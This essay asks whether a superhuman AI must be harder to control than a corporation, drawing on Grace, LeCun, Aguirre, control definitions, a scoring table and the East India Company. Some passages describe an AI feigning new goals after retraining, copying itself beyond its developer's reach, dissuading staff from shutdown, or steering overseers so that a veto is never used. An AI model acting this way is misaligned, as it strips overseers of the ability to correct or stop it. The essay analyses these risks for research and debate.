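# Must a Superhuman AI Be Harder to Control Than a Corporation?

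## The comparison with corporations and the argument in four premises

A corporation is a legal entity that people create by registering a charter with a state. It can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and it remains the same entity when its staff, managers and owners change. Large corporations accomplish things no single person could, and their aims often differ from what the public wants. Societies still keep them more or less in check through laws, courts, competitors and public pressure.

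Writers on artificial intelligence have treated this record as a precedent for superhuman AI, an AI system more capable than the most capable human at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some conclude that people could keep such a system in check too. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for instance, has pointed to law as the way societies already align companies with the common good. Others answer that a superhuman AI must be harder to control than a corporation because its intelligence would differ in kind.

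### Why a corporation counts as an artificial agent

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) argued that corporations already meet Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an intelligent agent, which is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A corporation does both through its people and equipment. It stores some knowledge in databases, reports and memos, but most in the minds and skills of its staff. It makes some inferences through fixed business processes. Others begin with one person's decision, which suitable colleagues check against the company's goals and priorities before anyone acts on it. Companies that fail to protect their wealth tend to disappear, so the survivors act as if they had a drive to survive. A robot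 may or may not have such a drive, depending on how people design it.

Kuipers argued that a corporation can be an agent distinct from the people in it, though he granted that a tiny company is indistinguishable from its founders. His example was Apple, which fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 and so could not have been the same agent as Jobs. He accepted that one could also describe the firing as office politics among senior managers. In his view, the politics was how the company decided, much as competing signals between neurons determine a brain's choice.

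The philosopher Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gave a more formal defence. List counts something as an intentional agent if it has representations of how things are and of how it would like them to be, and can act on both. Economists explain what firms do by ascribing goals and beliefs to them, and cannot explain it well otherwise. List argued that if an explanation cannot do without a property, that is a provisional reason to believe the property is real. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes an older, opposing view that a group's agency is only ever the sum of its members' agency. The comparison with AI holds on either view, because it requires only that corporations behave like goal-directed agents, which nobody in this dispute denies.

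Corporations can do more than an individual when work splits into many pieces small enough for individual people to do at the same time. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. The site places corporations closest to collective superintelligence, one of three forms of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes.

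Kuipers also argued that a corporation has no consciousness, so it cannot feel shame or guilt and has no conscience of its own. It also has no imagination and must rely on that of people like Jobs. He thought the risk of robots taking over the world was very small and worried more about companies, the largest of which negotiate with states as peers. He saw a danger that humans would be subjugated like chickens and dairy cows, but believed that better rules could prevent this.

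### Grace's parallel argument

Ten years later Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used corporations to test the reasoning behind fears of AI. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent ruin.) Writing for the research group AI Impacts, she set out the standard case in three steps:

- **Goals.** If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system will probably be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, and training may produce it even where nobody intended it.
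- **Bad goals.** The outcomes such systems aim at will probably be about as bad, for humans, as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify human values or how to instil a chosen goal reliably, and most goals give an agent reason to seize resources.
- **Power.** Such systems could take control of the future, either fast, through new technology and self-improvement, or slowly, by accumulating wealth and influence.

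Grace then rewrote the case with "corporation" in place of "AI". Most of the argument still holds. Corporations gain from pursuing goals consistently. No one has a procedure for giving a company exactly the goals that the public would choose. The standard case's example of a goal that is useful for a while and ruinous later was "maximize company revenue", which is already a corporate goal. A corporation also has more ability than any individual to gather money and influence. She admitted that a couple of parts do not apply to corporations (the remarks about machine learning are the clearest example) but judged that they were not essential.

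The conclusion of the rewritten argument is that corporations will very likely ruin the future. Grace agreed that the argument touches on real problems with corporations, but people do not generally consider those problems deadly to humanity. Since the same reasoning leads to the same conclusion about AI and corporations, and that conclusion seems credible only for AI, the argument proves too much and must be missing something.

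Grace also considered what the argument might be missing. Perhaps the humans who make up corporations can rein them in to some extent. Perhaps corporations are not smart enough to destroy the world, or not coherent enough, meaning that they do not pursue any one aim consistently. She did not dispute these explanations, but she said that anyone who relies on them should add them to the original argument, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

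This objection challenges an argument but does not show that AI is safe. It also relies on common opinion and a few centuries of corporate history, which cannot prove that corporations will never do irreparable harm. Grace herself concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she saw no way to get from there to "overwhelmingly likely". AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* still lists the objection against the argument from competent AI agents with the wrong goals, as a request to explain why human groups are not an existential risk.

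### Jenner and Treutlein's reply

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, wrote that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. A company can outdo individuals, but it employs only a small fraction of humanity. It would be more dangerous if its members were extremely well coordinated, but in practice they only partly share its aims, and coordinating them takes considerable effort. Jenner and Treutlein did think economic incentives might lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, though far more slowly than AI capabilities improve.

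Grace defined superhuman systems as "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". Jenner and Treutlein objected that too much then depends on "somewhat", and asked instead whether developers will keep building more capable systems until some of them can overpower humanity. They expected so, because people want things that are very hard to achieve, such as preventing all disease, and because competition keeps raising the difficulty. For example, an AI system might place advertisements well enough to win an election, but once the other party has one too, winning requires a system that can beat it. On this account, a slightly superhuman AI might well resemble a corporation, but AI systems would keep improving past that point and corporations would not.

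A reader of their post objected that the threshold for overpowering humanity moves, because people gain experience in controlling AI and may use some systems to keep others in check. The reader added that, by the same logic as the reply, improving weapons should by now have enabled a single soldier to conquer the world. The answer was that AI would probably improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it. The comparison with corporations cannot settle whether that forecast is right.

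Jenner and Treutlein's point about headcount is also weaker against states than against companies. The governments of the United States and China are much larger than any firm, and both hold nuclear arsenals that many people regard as a grave danger to humanity. The record of human organisations is therefore less comforting when it includes states.

The differences cited in the reply are quantitative: how many minds there are, how well they are coordinated, and how much room there is to grow. The reply would therefore hold even if an AI system thought exactly as people do. The claim that superhuman AI must be harder to control because its intelligence is of a different kind is separate and needs its own support.

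### The argument from kind

Versions of that claim are common. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found five chains from four speakers arguing roughly that a superintelligent AI need not resemble a human mind, so its thinking may lie outside human imagination. In these chains, people will therefore fail to predict or even recognise what the AI is doing, and it will be able to dominate them. AISafety.info, comparing AI with corporations, makes the milder claim that future systems might think exceptional thoughts, at high speed and in great numbers, and so pose challenges that corporations never have.

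Stated in full, the argument from kind has four premises:

- **Premise 1.** Corporations can be controlled well enough by the means societies have.
- **Premise 2.** A superhuman AI's intelligence would differ in kind from a corporation's, not only in amount.
- **Premise 3.** That difference would defeat the means of control that work on corporations.
- **Premise 4.** No means of control that exist only for AI would make up for the loss.

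The conclusion is that a superhuman AI must be harder to control than a corporation. Simple algebra shows how the premises combine. Let *S* be the control that a society has over a corporation, *L* the part of that control that would fail against a superhuman AI, and *G* the control people would gain from means that exist only for AI. Control over the AI is then *S* − *L* + *G*, so the AI is harder to control than the corporation exactly when *G* is smaller than *L*. If *S* is 10 and *L* is 6, *G* would have to be at least 6 for the AI to be no harder to control. Real means of control do not add up so neatly (a court order has little effect if nobody can see whether anyone obeys it), but the sum shows what happens when a premise fails.

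Without Premise 1, *S* may be close to zero. *L* cannot be larger than *S*, so AI would have little control to escape, and even a small *G* would make it easier to control than a corporation, though societies would control neither. Without Premise 2, the AI has more of what corporations already have, and more of the same controls, such as larger fines and more inspectors, might suffice. Premise 3 connects a difference in intelligence to a loss of control. An entity might reason in a wholly foreign way and still need money, electricity and permission to operate, all of which people can withhold. If Premise 4 is false, AI escapes some of the controls that bind companies but falls under others. For example, a developer can copy software, test the copy a thousand times and discard it, which a government cannot do with a company.

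The argument therefore needs all four premises. Someone who gives Premise 1 a probability of 80 per cent, and each later premise 80 per cent assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all four are true at about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The conclusion is at least that likely, because a superhuman AI could be harder to control for some other reason, such as the ones Jenner and Treutlein gave. Refuting a premise would therefore defeat this argument without showing that the conclusion is false.

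### "Must", "will probably" and "could"

People who discuss AI control often slide between claims of very different strength. In terms of the sum above, "must be harder" means that *G* is smaller than *L* for every possible superhuman AI. "Will probably be harder" means that this holds for most of the systems developers are likely to build, and "could be harder" means that it holds for at least one possible system. None of the three means that people could not control the AI at all. A system might be harder to control than an oil company and still be controllable enough, but most writers on the subject have outright loss of control in mind.

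Showing that a superhuman AI "must" be harder to control than a corporation would take a general argument that follows from what superhuman AI is and holds without exception. Tests on particular systems could not establish this, and a single workable design that people controlled as well as they control a company would refute it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre comes closest to making such an argument. Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that Aguirre argues from "the incommensurability in speed, complexity, and depth of thought" between humans and superintelligence, which makes control "either impossible or meaningless". But a system slightly better than the best human at every task would also be superhuman, and it need not be incommensurable with humans. In the essay Keep the Future Human, Aguirre writes that superintelligence is something "we absolutely will not control", but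 this is a confident forecast of where the present course leads, and a change of course could falsify it.

A claim about what "will probably" happen needs evidence about which systems developers will build, how well controls hold up as those systems become more capable, and how quickly the controls improve. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make such a claim. They hold that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is (getting an AI to pursue what the people it serves want), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system arrives. Evidence can bear on all three questions,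 which is an advantage of arguing for "probably" rather than "must".

A coherent scenario that nobody has ruled out is enough to support the claim that a superhuman AI could be harder to control than a corporation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues for caution on the grounds that there are scenarios in which people irreversibly lose control of AI agents, no one has shown them to be impossible, and their likelihood is unknown. Since the harm would be extreme, the paper invokes the precautionary principle. That is a serious reason for care, but it does little to distinguish AI from corporations, because one can also imagine a company that escapes its regulators for good. The claim that AI could be harder to control is also compatible with the claim that it could be easier.

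### Rival answers

Not everyone who expects trouble traces it to the same source, and each answer picks out a different feature on which controllability depends.

One possible reason a superhuman AI would be harder to control than a corporation is its kind of intelligence. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that corporations far surpass individuals only on work that many people can do in parallel, a limit a superintelligence would not have. Another possible reason is speed. According to Import AI, Aguirre illustrates this with a chief executive who runs at a fiftieth of the company's pace and whom the staff learn to work around. On a third view, control depends entirely on monitoring, so people can control even a far more intelligent entity as long as they can observe what it does or plans in time to act.

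The remaining answer concerns what the entity is made of. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of legal personality, argues that the analogy between corporations and AI fails because people can trace a corporation's decisions back to human agents and shareholders. Kuipers imagined a company with no human workers or shareholders. If composition is what matters, such a company would lack much of what makes today's companies governable, even if it were no smarter or faster than they are.

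## What it means to control something more capable than oneself

Comparing how hard two things are to control requires a definition of control that fits both. One that fits both a company and a machine is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's from 1984, as quoted in *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, a page on military ethics: A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal range of states A wants. So A must have intentions about B and the ability to carry them out. But the definition ignores how long this takes and how much harm it does. Suppose a government could make a bank give up a risky practice, but only after ten years in court and a recession. That would meet Dennett's definition, though most citizens probably wouldn't call it control.

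Comparing entities as different as an AI and a corporation requires a fuller definition of controllability. An entity is controllable to the extent that specified people can use specified means to get it to do what they decide and stop it from doing what they forbid, without sacrificing too much. A claim about controllability is incomplete unless it specifies who would control which behaviour, by what means, how soon and at what sacrifice.

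How much control is possible can depend on who is trying to exercise it. A multinational's largest shareholders can replace its directors, while people who live next to one of its factories can do little more than complain or sue. Several parties may also share control of an AI agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of reversing an agent's effects on its surroundings to whoever controls the environment it runs in, which may be the business that deploys it, the platform provider or both.

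Whether people can use a means of control also depends on how much time they have and how much harm using it would do. Guidance from the University of York points out that people can override an AI system's decision only if they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that still has the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to keep essential services running afterwards. Governments face the same difficulty with very large banks.

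### Control as setting and getting goals

Writers who warn of losing control to AI rarely define what people would lose, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). Most of them mean that people could no longer constrain the AI system. The paper starts instead from what people want to achieve, since a farmer with a great harvest still goes hungry if he cannot cook it. It defines control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" that are not already certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens anyway, or an honest lottery, which no one can reliably win.

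On their account, control requires four things. People must be able to set goals and replace the ones that fail. They need a control loop that repeatedly senses the surroundings, decides what to do and intervenes. They also need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that takes the temperature once a year. Finally, any part of the system that has its own goals must pursue goals that serve the whole system.

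Chin and colleagues express the result as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which equals "yes" when the goal *g* is plausible and the system *s* can reliably achieve it. People are in control of *g* if the function equals "yes" for at least one system available to them. They may therefore be in control of one goal but not another, even when the second is a step towards the first. A delivery company can get its parcels to customers on time even though each driver decides how to drive the truck. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing every sheep.

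People can control something more capable than themselves by using a system that keeps a few results they care about within bounds. A company's owners, for example, do not need to be able to do its engineers' work. Ashby's condition still applies, and it becomes more demanding as the entity being controlled grows more resourceful. If the entity can do something for which its owners have no adequate response, they lose control of whichever goal that affects.

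The definition also leads the paper to claim that people can lose control because of AI far less capable than a superintelligence. If AI-generated fake evidence swamps a court, judges can no longer reliably reach sound verdicts. Similarly, AI agents working on the code of the cloud service AWS could inadvertently shut it down and disrupt communications around the world. In both cases people lose control without the AI gaining any. Chin and colleagues conclude that the potential for such losses has long existed.

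These cases show that intelligence and loss of control aren't simply linked, but partly because they use "loss of control" broadly. In this sense, a truck driver who dies at the wheel has also lost control, because he can no longer set goals, and a flood could disable a courthouse as thoroughly as fake evidence could. To compare a corporation with an AI system, we need to ask the narrower question of how far people can direct and stop each one. The broader sense helps in judging the stakes, since the harm of failing to control something depends on which goals people can no longer reach.

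### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) narrowed the idea of control that Chin and colleagues had widened. Manheim and Homewood were concerned that rules such as the European Union's AI Act require human oversight without a settled meaning for the term, so a developer might comply by having someone who only ticks a box.

They use "control" only for operational measures that people take to prevent failures, either before or while a system runs. They use "oversight" for review after the fact and for policy and governance work, which aims to detect failures, repair the damage or give people reasons to be more careful. With a hospital infusion pump, for instance, a built-in dose limit is control, and an inquiry after an overdose is oversight. Other writers do not separate the two. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) counts regulatory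 oversight and audit trails as part of human controllability.

The distinction matters for corporations because much of what societies do to them, such as imposing fines, awarding damages and prosecuting, follows a harm and therefore counts as oversight rather than control. Manheim and Homewood accept that liability can make managers more careful beforehand, but they consider such methods insufficient for preventing loss of control of AI systems. Merger approvals and drug licences are closer to control because a regulator can refuse them in advance. The same standard has to apply to corporations and AI systems. If a fine counts as control when it deters an oil company, then anything that deters an AI system counts too. Under a standard that counts only prevention, people control corporations less than they tend to suppose.

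Corporate boards cannot accomplish control, monitoring and oversight all at once, according to a review by Cullen and Brennan (2017) that Manheim and Homewood draw on. The review took control to mean "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Directors have more authority over a company than almost anyone else, so the finding suggests that controlling a corporation is less of a solved problem than people usually assume.

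### Alignment, influence and containment

An entity is aligned with the people it serves when it pursues what they want, whether or not they can compel it to. In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast interview, Anthony Aguirre illustrated the difference between alignment and control with families. Parents usually try very hard to keep their children safe, though the children do not control them. Employees may disagree with their chief executive about nearly everything and still follow orders. People who were certain of an entity's alignment would have little need to control it, but without control they have nothing to fall back on if they have misjudged its aims.

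Influence makes an entity more or less likely to do something but does not guarantee the outcome. A newspaper that exposes a polluted river may shame a chemical company into cleaning it up, or the company may wait for readers to lose interest. Some social theorists doubt that outsiders can ever do more than influence a complex system. Chin and colleagues reply that the difference between influence and control is largely one of framing. Someone who understands a system well enough to steer it reliably towards a chosen result controls it, even if indirectly, so influence gradually becomes control as it grows more reliable.

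Physical containment limits where an entity can go and what it can touch. A safety cage around an industrial robot stops its arm from hitting anyone but cannot make the robot weld a car door correctly. The cage provides only one half of controllability, stopping what people forbid. Developers can contain software similarly by running it in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems. A corporation has no body to contain, and if the police lock its headquarters, the staff can keep working from home.

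Bostrom also separates containment from alignment. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of one of his chapters, calls getting an AI system to fulfil its developer's wishes the second principal-agent problem. Of the two methods it describes, capability control limits what the system can do, while motivation selection shapes its goals. The first principal-agent problem, getting an employee to carry out a sponsor's wishes, already arises throughout every corporation.

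### Aguirre's five requirements

"Meaningful human control" is a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36, and they note that it still has no universally accepted definition. Aguirre breaks it down into five requirements:

- **Comprehensibility.** People can understand what the entity is doing and why.
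- **Changing goals.** They can alter what it is trying to achieve.
- **Behavioural boundaries.** They can set limits on what it may do.
- **Overriding decisions.** They can say no to a particular decision.
- **Emergency shutdown.** They can turn it off.

He gave much the same list in the Clearer Thinking interview. The requirements cover only the means of control, so anyone comparing an AI with a corporation also has to specify who controls each and under what circumstances.

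The comparison below covers three cases. The first is a large multinational that its home government is trying to control. The second is a current AI model that runs on its developer's computers, with the developer's staff in charge. The third is a hypothetical superhuman AI that is far more capable than the best human. It acts alone for long periods, it runs only on its developer's computers, and nobody knows whether it is inclined to cooperate. The scores are rough judgements, meant to show how a comparison works. A 4 means that the controllers can do the thing reliably, soon and without giving up much, and a 0 means that they cannot do it at all.

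| Requirement | Large multinational | Current AI model | Hypothetical superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | 3: records are in human languages and witnesses can testify, but nobody grasps the whole | 1: staff can read every output but understand little of the network that produces it | 0: the reasoning may be beyond anyone, and its explanations may mislead |
| Changing goals | 1: taxes and fines alter what is profitable, but the pursuit of profit remains | 3: staff can retrain it, with some unintended effects | 1: staff can retrain it, but it may feign the new goals |
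| Behavioural boundaries | 2: laws set limits, but inspectors find many breaches late | 2: permissions and filters usually hold, but some users get round them | 1: limits hold only if designers foresaw every way round them |
| Overriding decisions | 2: courts can block decisions that come to their notice, often after months | 3: staff can insist on approving each action if they accept the delay | 1: staff can refuse a proposal but may be unable to judge it |
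| Emergency shutdown | 1: there is no single switch, and foreign subsidiaries carry on | 4: staff can switch off the computers | 3: staff can do the same unless it has copied itself elsewhere or dissuaded them |

The multinational does best on comprehensibility. Its plans exist in emails, contracts and accounts that an investigator can read, and its employees can explain them. It does worst on changing goals and on shutdown. If a government makes pollution expensive, the company will pollute less, but its goal will still be profit. A government can dissolve a company registered under its own laws, but a subsidiary abroad is usually a separate legal entity governed by another state's laws. If the company runs payment systems or supplies a country's medicines, closing it may cause more harm than the government can accept.

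So if all five requirements are strictly necessary, large multinationals are not under meaningful human control either. That would undermine Premise 1, which holds that societies can control corporations well enough. It is more useful to treat the requirements as matters of degree.

The marks for the current model depend heavily on where it runs. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run a copy. Manheim and Homewood note that the developer then generally has no oversight of how others deploy it, and that users can remove its safeguards by training it further. If the current model's weights were published, its mark for shutdown would fall from 4 to 0. The marks also depend on who the controller is. A government that wants to change or stop a hosted model normally has to act through the company that hosts it, so it first faces the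 delays and appeals in the corporate column.

Aguirre would probably consider even the low marks in the last column too generous. He told Clearer Thinking that people controlling a superintelligence would be "like a fern controlling General Motors". The comparison exaggerates, because a fern has no intentions about General Motors and did not build it. In the executive summary of Keep the Future Human, he calls superhuman AI uncontrollable because people could neither understand nor predict it. That reasoning conflates being able to predict a system with being able to stop it. A chess grandmaster cannot predict the moves of a strong chess program but can easily close it. The program has no means of preventing that, but a superhuman agent might.

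This doubt matters most for the rows on overriding and shutdown. The Singapore Consensus requires that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent cannot tamper with the mechanism. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a related property called shutdown instructability, a variant of corrigibility, which requires an agent to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. They prove that an agent with this property shuts down when appropriate, preserves human autonomy and avoids harming the user. But developers would still have to build a superhuman system that has the property, and according to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), nobody has yet demonstrated constraints that such a system could not get around.

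*The Veto Variable* (2026) explains why influence on the overseer deserves attention. A human veto threatens nearly any goal that an agent regards as settled, unless the agent believes that the veto might correct the agent's mistakes. An agent devoted to human welfare would have no reason to harm the people who hold the veto, but it could still arrange things so that they never use it. The veto would then exist but have no effect. A 3 for shutdown assumes that this has not happened.

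### Why the marks need weights

In the table, the current model is easier to control than the multinational in three respects, harder in one and equal in one, so neither is definitely "less controllable" until someone decides how much each requirement matters. An entity that does worse than another on at least one requirement and better on none is less controllable whatever positive weights people choose. If it does better on even one requirement, a large enough weight on that requirement will make it the more controllable of the two.

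With equal weights, the multinational scores 9 (3 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 1) and the superhuman AI scores 6 (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 3), so the AI is harder to control. Counting shutdown twice narrows the gap to 10 against 9, and counting it three times makes the AI easier to control, by 12 to 11. Someone who cares mainly about being able to end a disaster might reasonably choose the last weighting, but someone who wants to direct the entity from day to day would not.

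Suppose the AI has copied itself to computers its developer cannot reach. Its marks for shutdown and for changing goals both drop to 0, and it does worse than the multinational on every requirement. The AI is then harder to control whatever weights people choose, whereas before the escape the answer depended on their priorities.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) locates the imminent danger in how much control an AI system has over critical infrastructure, regardless of its intelligence. That gives most of the weight to one requirement, behavioural boundaries, where the multinational leads by 2 to 1. But it also makes the verdict depend on what each entity already controls. A company that operates a national power grid could be a more urgent problem than a brilliant AI system with access to nothing. The paper concedes that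 its approach fails if an agent gets past the safeguards and acts immediately, before anyone responds.

Adding up marks assumes that strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks some types of control over AI may be possible in certain situations, but that partial control probably won't be enough in most cases. An extreme version of this view would rank each entity by its lowest mark. The multinational, with a lowest mark of 1, would then count as easier to control than the superhuman AI, with a lowest mark of 0, however easily the developer could switch the AI off. That seems too strict where a shutdown is quick and causes little disruption, since people can stop a machine they don't understand as soon as it worries them, but about right where the harm is irreversible and they would notice it only afterwards.

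## How well corporations are controlled

LeCun has argued for years that societies can control corporations well enough (Premise 1), and he infers from this that law can control AI too.

### LeCun's argument from law

In Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun* (2017), an interviewer asked LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory, about a hedge fund's trading program that would buy up food and then destroy the rest of the world's supply because that was the most profitable strategy. LeCun answered that society has "a lot of checks and balances" to stop evil from gaining infinite power. He said that most companies work for neither good nor evil but maximise profits, and that rules and laws keep the economy from going haywire. He expected "the same thing for AI."

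LeCun gave a fuller version two years later, in an online discussion reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He wrote that humanity has been correcting misaligned values for millennia. Parents teach their children how to behave, and laws against theft give even the unscrupulous a reason not to steal. Societies do the same for "super-human and super-intelligent entities, such as corporations and governments". He conceded that this "occasionally fails" and called such failures a more immediate existential threat than AI. He also expected AI to be much easier to control than human organisations because engineers can change its objectives directly, a claim that concerns Premise 4.

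In 2023 LeCun again offered corporate law as a precedent, in a Twitter exchange with Yudkowsky. That year he also discussed a proposed six-month pause in AI development with Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun argued that governments should regulate products but not research. If a product does real harm in a small trial, he said, people should stop its release and fix the fault. The first cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and engineers and governments made driving safer step by step. Ng added that governments can pass laws forcing companies to shut down their servers.

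LeCun's more recent statements compare AI to staff. *‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’* (Shibu, 2025) reports that he told a conference in March 2025 that people will have a boss-and-staff relationship with superintelligent AI. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discussed AI systems that surpass scientists at research, and LeCun predicted that "we will still be their boss" and will tell them what to work on. A human boss has authority partly because he can stop an employee's pay and because courts enforce contracts, so this comparison also needs an explanation of what would make the AI obey.

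The technology site Gizmodo responded to the 2017 interview by writing that harming people is sometimes very profitable. Americans rely on agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to prevent such harm, and Gizmodo wrote that the US government was dismantling those agencies.

In the 2019 debate, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio pointed to companies that lie to sell cigarettes or oil. LeCun argued that society needs a way to change objectives quickly, and cited Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier. Stuart Russell replied that this example supported his own argument. He said Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people, and that nobody could switch it off because it ran inside a corporation that exists to maximise profit.

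### The means that societies use

Much of the control societies have over companies comes from legal liability, in the form of damages and fines. In 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for months. BP put its total costs at about $62 billion. But shareholders can lose only the money they put in, so victims and governments can never collect more than the company has.

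Licensing lets a regulator stop a company before it does harm. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States, and Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly refused to approve it without better evidence that it was safe. In the countries that allowed its sale, the drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. But legislators require licences only where they already recognise a danger, and the regulator often has to rely on the applicant's own data.

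Owners control a corporation through its board of directors, which they elect and which can dismiss the chief executive. In 2021 the investment fund Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02 per cent of the oil company ExxonMobil. It persuaded larger shareholders that the company was unprepared for a shift away from fossil fuels, and three of its candidates won seats on the board. Most owners want a good return, though, so they protect the public only when doing so also protects their investment. At Meta, Facebook's parent company, ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, because he holds a majority of the votes.

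The other means of control depend on courts to enforce them. A judge can order a company to stop an activity, compel it to hand over documents, and hold its executives in contempt if they refuse. But a court acts only when someone brings a case, and a rich defendant can prolong it for years.

The most drastic remedy is to break up or destroy a company. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that split the oil company Standard Oil into 34 parts. Destroying a firm is rarer, partly because nobody can undo it. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff shredded papers about Enron, a client that had collapsed in a fraud scandal. Its clients left, and the firm, which had about 85,000 employees, fell apart. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then almost nothing of the firm remained.

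### When a penalty deters

Liability prevents harm only if managers expect to lose by breaking the rules. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in these terms in 1968. Let *B* be the benefit a company gets from breaking a rule, *p* the probability that the authorities catch and punish it, and *F* the penalty. For a company that cares only about profit, breaking the rule does not pay if

*p* × *F* > *B*.

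Suppose a factory can save $2 million by dumping waste in a river. If it has a 30 per cent chance of being caught and fined $10 million, the expected penalty is $3 million, so obeying the law is cheaper. Suppose also that a carmaker can earn $500 million by hiding a defect, with a 10 per cent chance of being caught and fined $2 billion. The expected penalty is only $200 million, so hiding the defect pays.

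To deter the carmaker by fines alone, the government would need a penalty above $5 billion. If the company is worth $4 billion, it could not pay that much, and the government would have to raise the chance of discovery above 12.5 per cent instead. The government could also threaten the managers with prison, which works even when the company has no money left.

Delay also weakens deterrence. A company that can earn 7 per cent a year on its money needs to set aside only about $2.6 million today to pay a $10 million fine in 20 years. If the factory expects that delay, its expected penalty falls from $3 million to about $780,000, and dumping the waste becomes profitable.

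Russell's comments in the 2019 debate suggest where the condition is likely to hold. Pollution is fairly easy to measure, so governments can tax or fine it, "unless the offender is too powerful". He thought manipulation of people's preferences and beliefs was much harder to put a price on. A powerful offender can reduce both *p* and *F* by lobbying for fewer inspectors and lower fines. Where harmful conduct is legal, *F* is zero, so the condition cannot hold. Bengio suggested penalising companies that hurt the common good even when they break no explicit law.

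The calculation leaves out much of what deters corporate misconduct, including employees' consciences and the fear of losing customers. It also assumes that executives know *p*, though they may badly misjudge their chance of getting caught. But it shows that outlawing something is far from enough to control it. Gizmodo's complaint about the agencies is also relevant, since a government that dismisses half its inspectors lowers *p* even if the law stays the same.

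### The East India Company

Critics of LeCun's exchange with Yudkowsky brought up the English East India Company, probably the worst failure of corporate control on record. Elizabeth I chartered it on 31 December 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. For a century and a half it was mainly a trading business with fortified posts on the Indian coast, although in 1661 Charles II gave it the right to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers.

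In 1757 an East India Company force of about 3,000 men under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, after Clive conspired with one of the ruler's commanders. Eight years later the Mughal emperor, whose army the Company had also beaten, granted it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and the neighbouring provinces. A corporation with shareholders in London now governed some 20 million people. When famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, the Company's officials kept collecting taxes. Estimates of the death toll range from just over one million to ten million.

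Parliament intervened when the Company ran short of money. In 1772 its directors asked the government for a loan, and ministers attached conditions. The Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general, set up a supreme court in Calcutta and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence from India. Pitt's India Act of 1784 put the Company's political and military business under a government Board of Control.

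The government was now in charge on paper, but the Company kept conquering territory, sometimes against instructions that took months to arrive by sea. By a common estimate, its army had about 260,000 men by 1803, roughly twice as many as Britain's own. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and stopped its remaining trade in an act of 1833, which left it as an administrator. After Indian soldiers in its army rebelled in 1857, the Government of India Act of 1858 transferred its territories and troops to the Crown. The Company survived until 1874.

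It took Parliament 85 years to remove the East India Company from power after first seriously trying to control it, partly because many members of Parliament owned its shares. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects superintelligent AI agents to be subject to law and also to use contracts and courts for their own ends. The Company likewise obeyed the acts of Parliament that it could not prevent, and for two centuries its directors negotiated charters that suited them.

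It also matters who regained control. The British government eventually got the Company to carry out its decisions, but the people of Bengal, who had suffered most, gained no such control. The British Crown replaced the Company as their foreign ruler.

### What the tobacco companies knew

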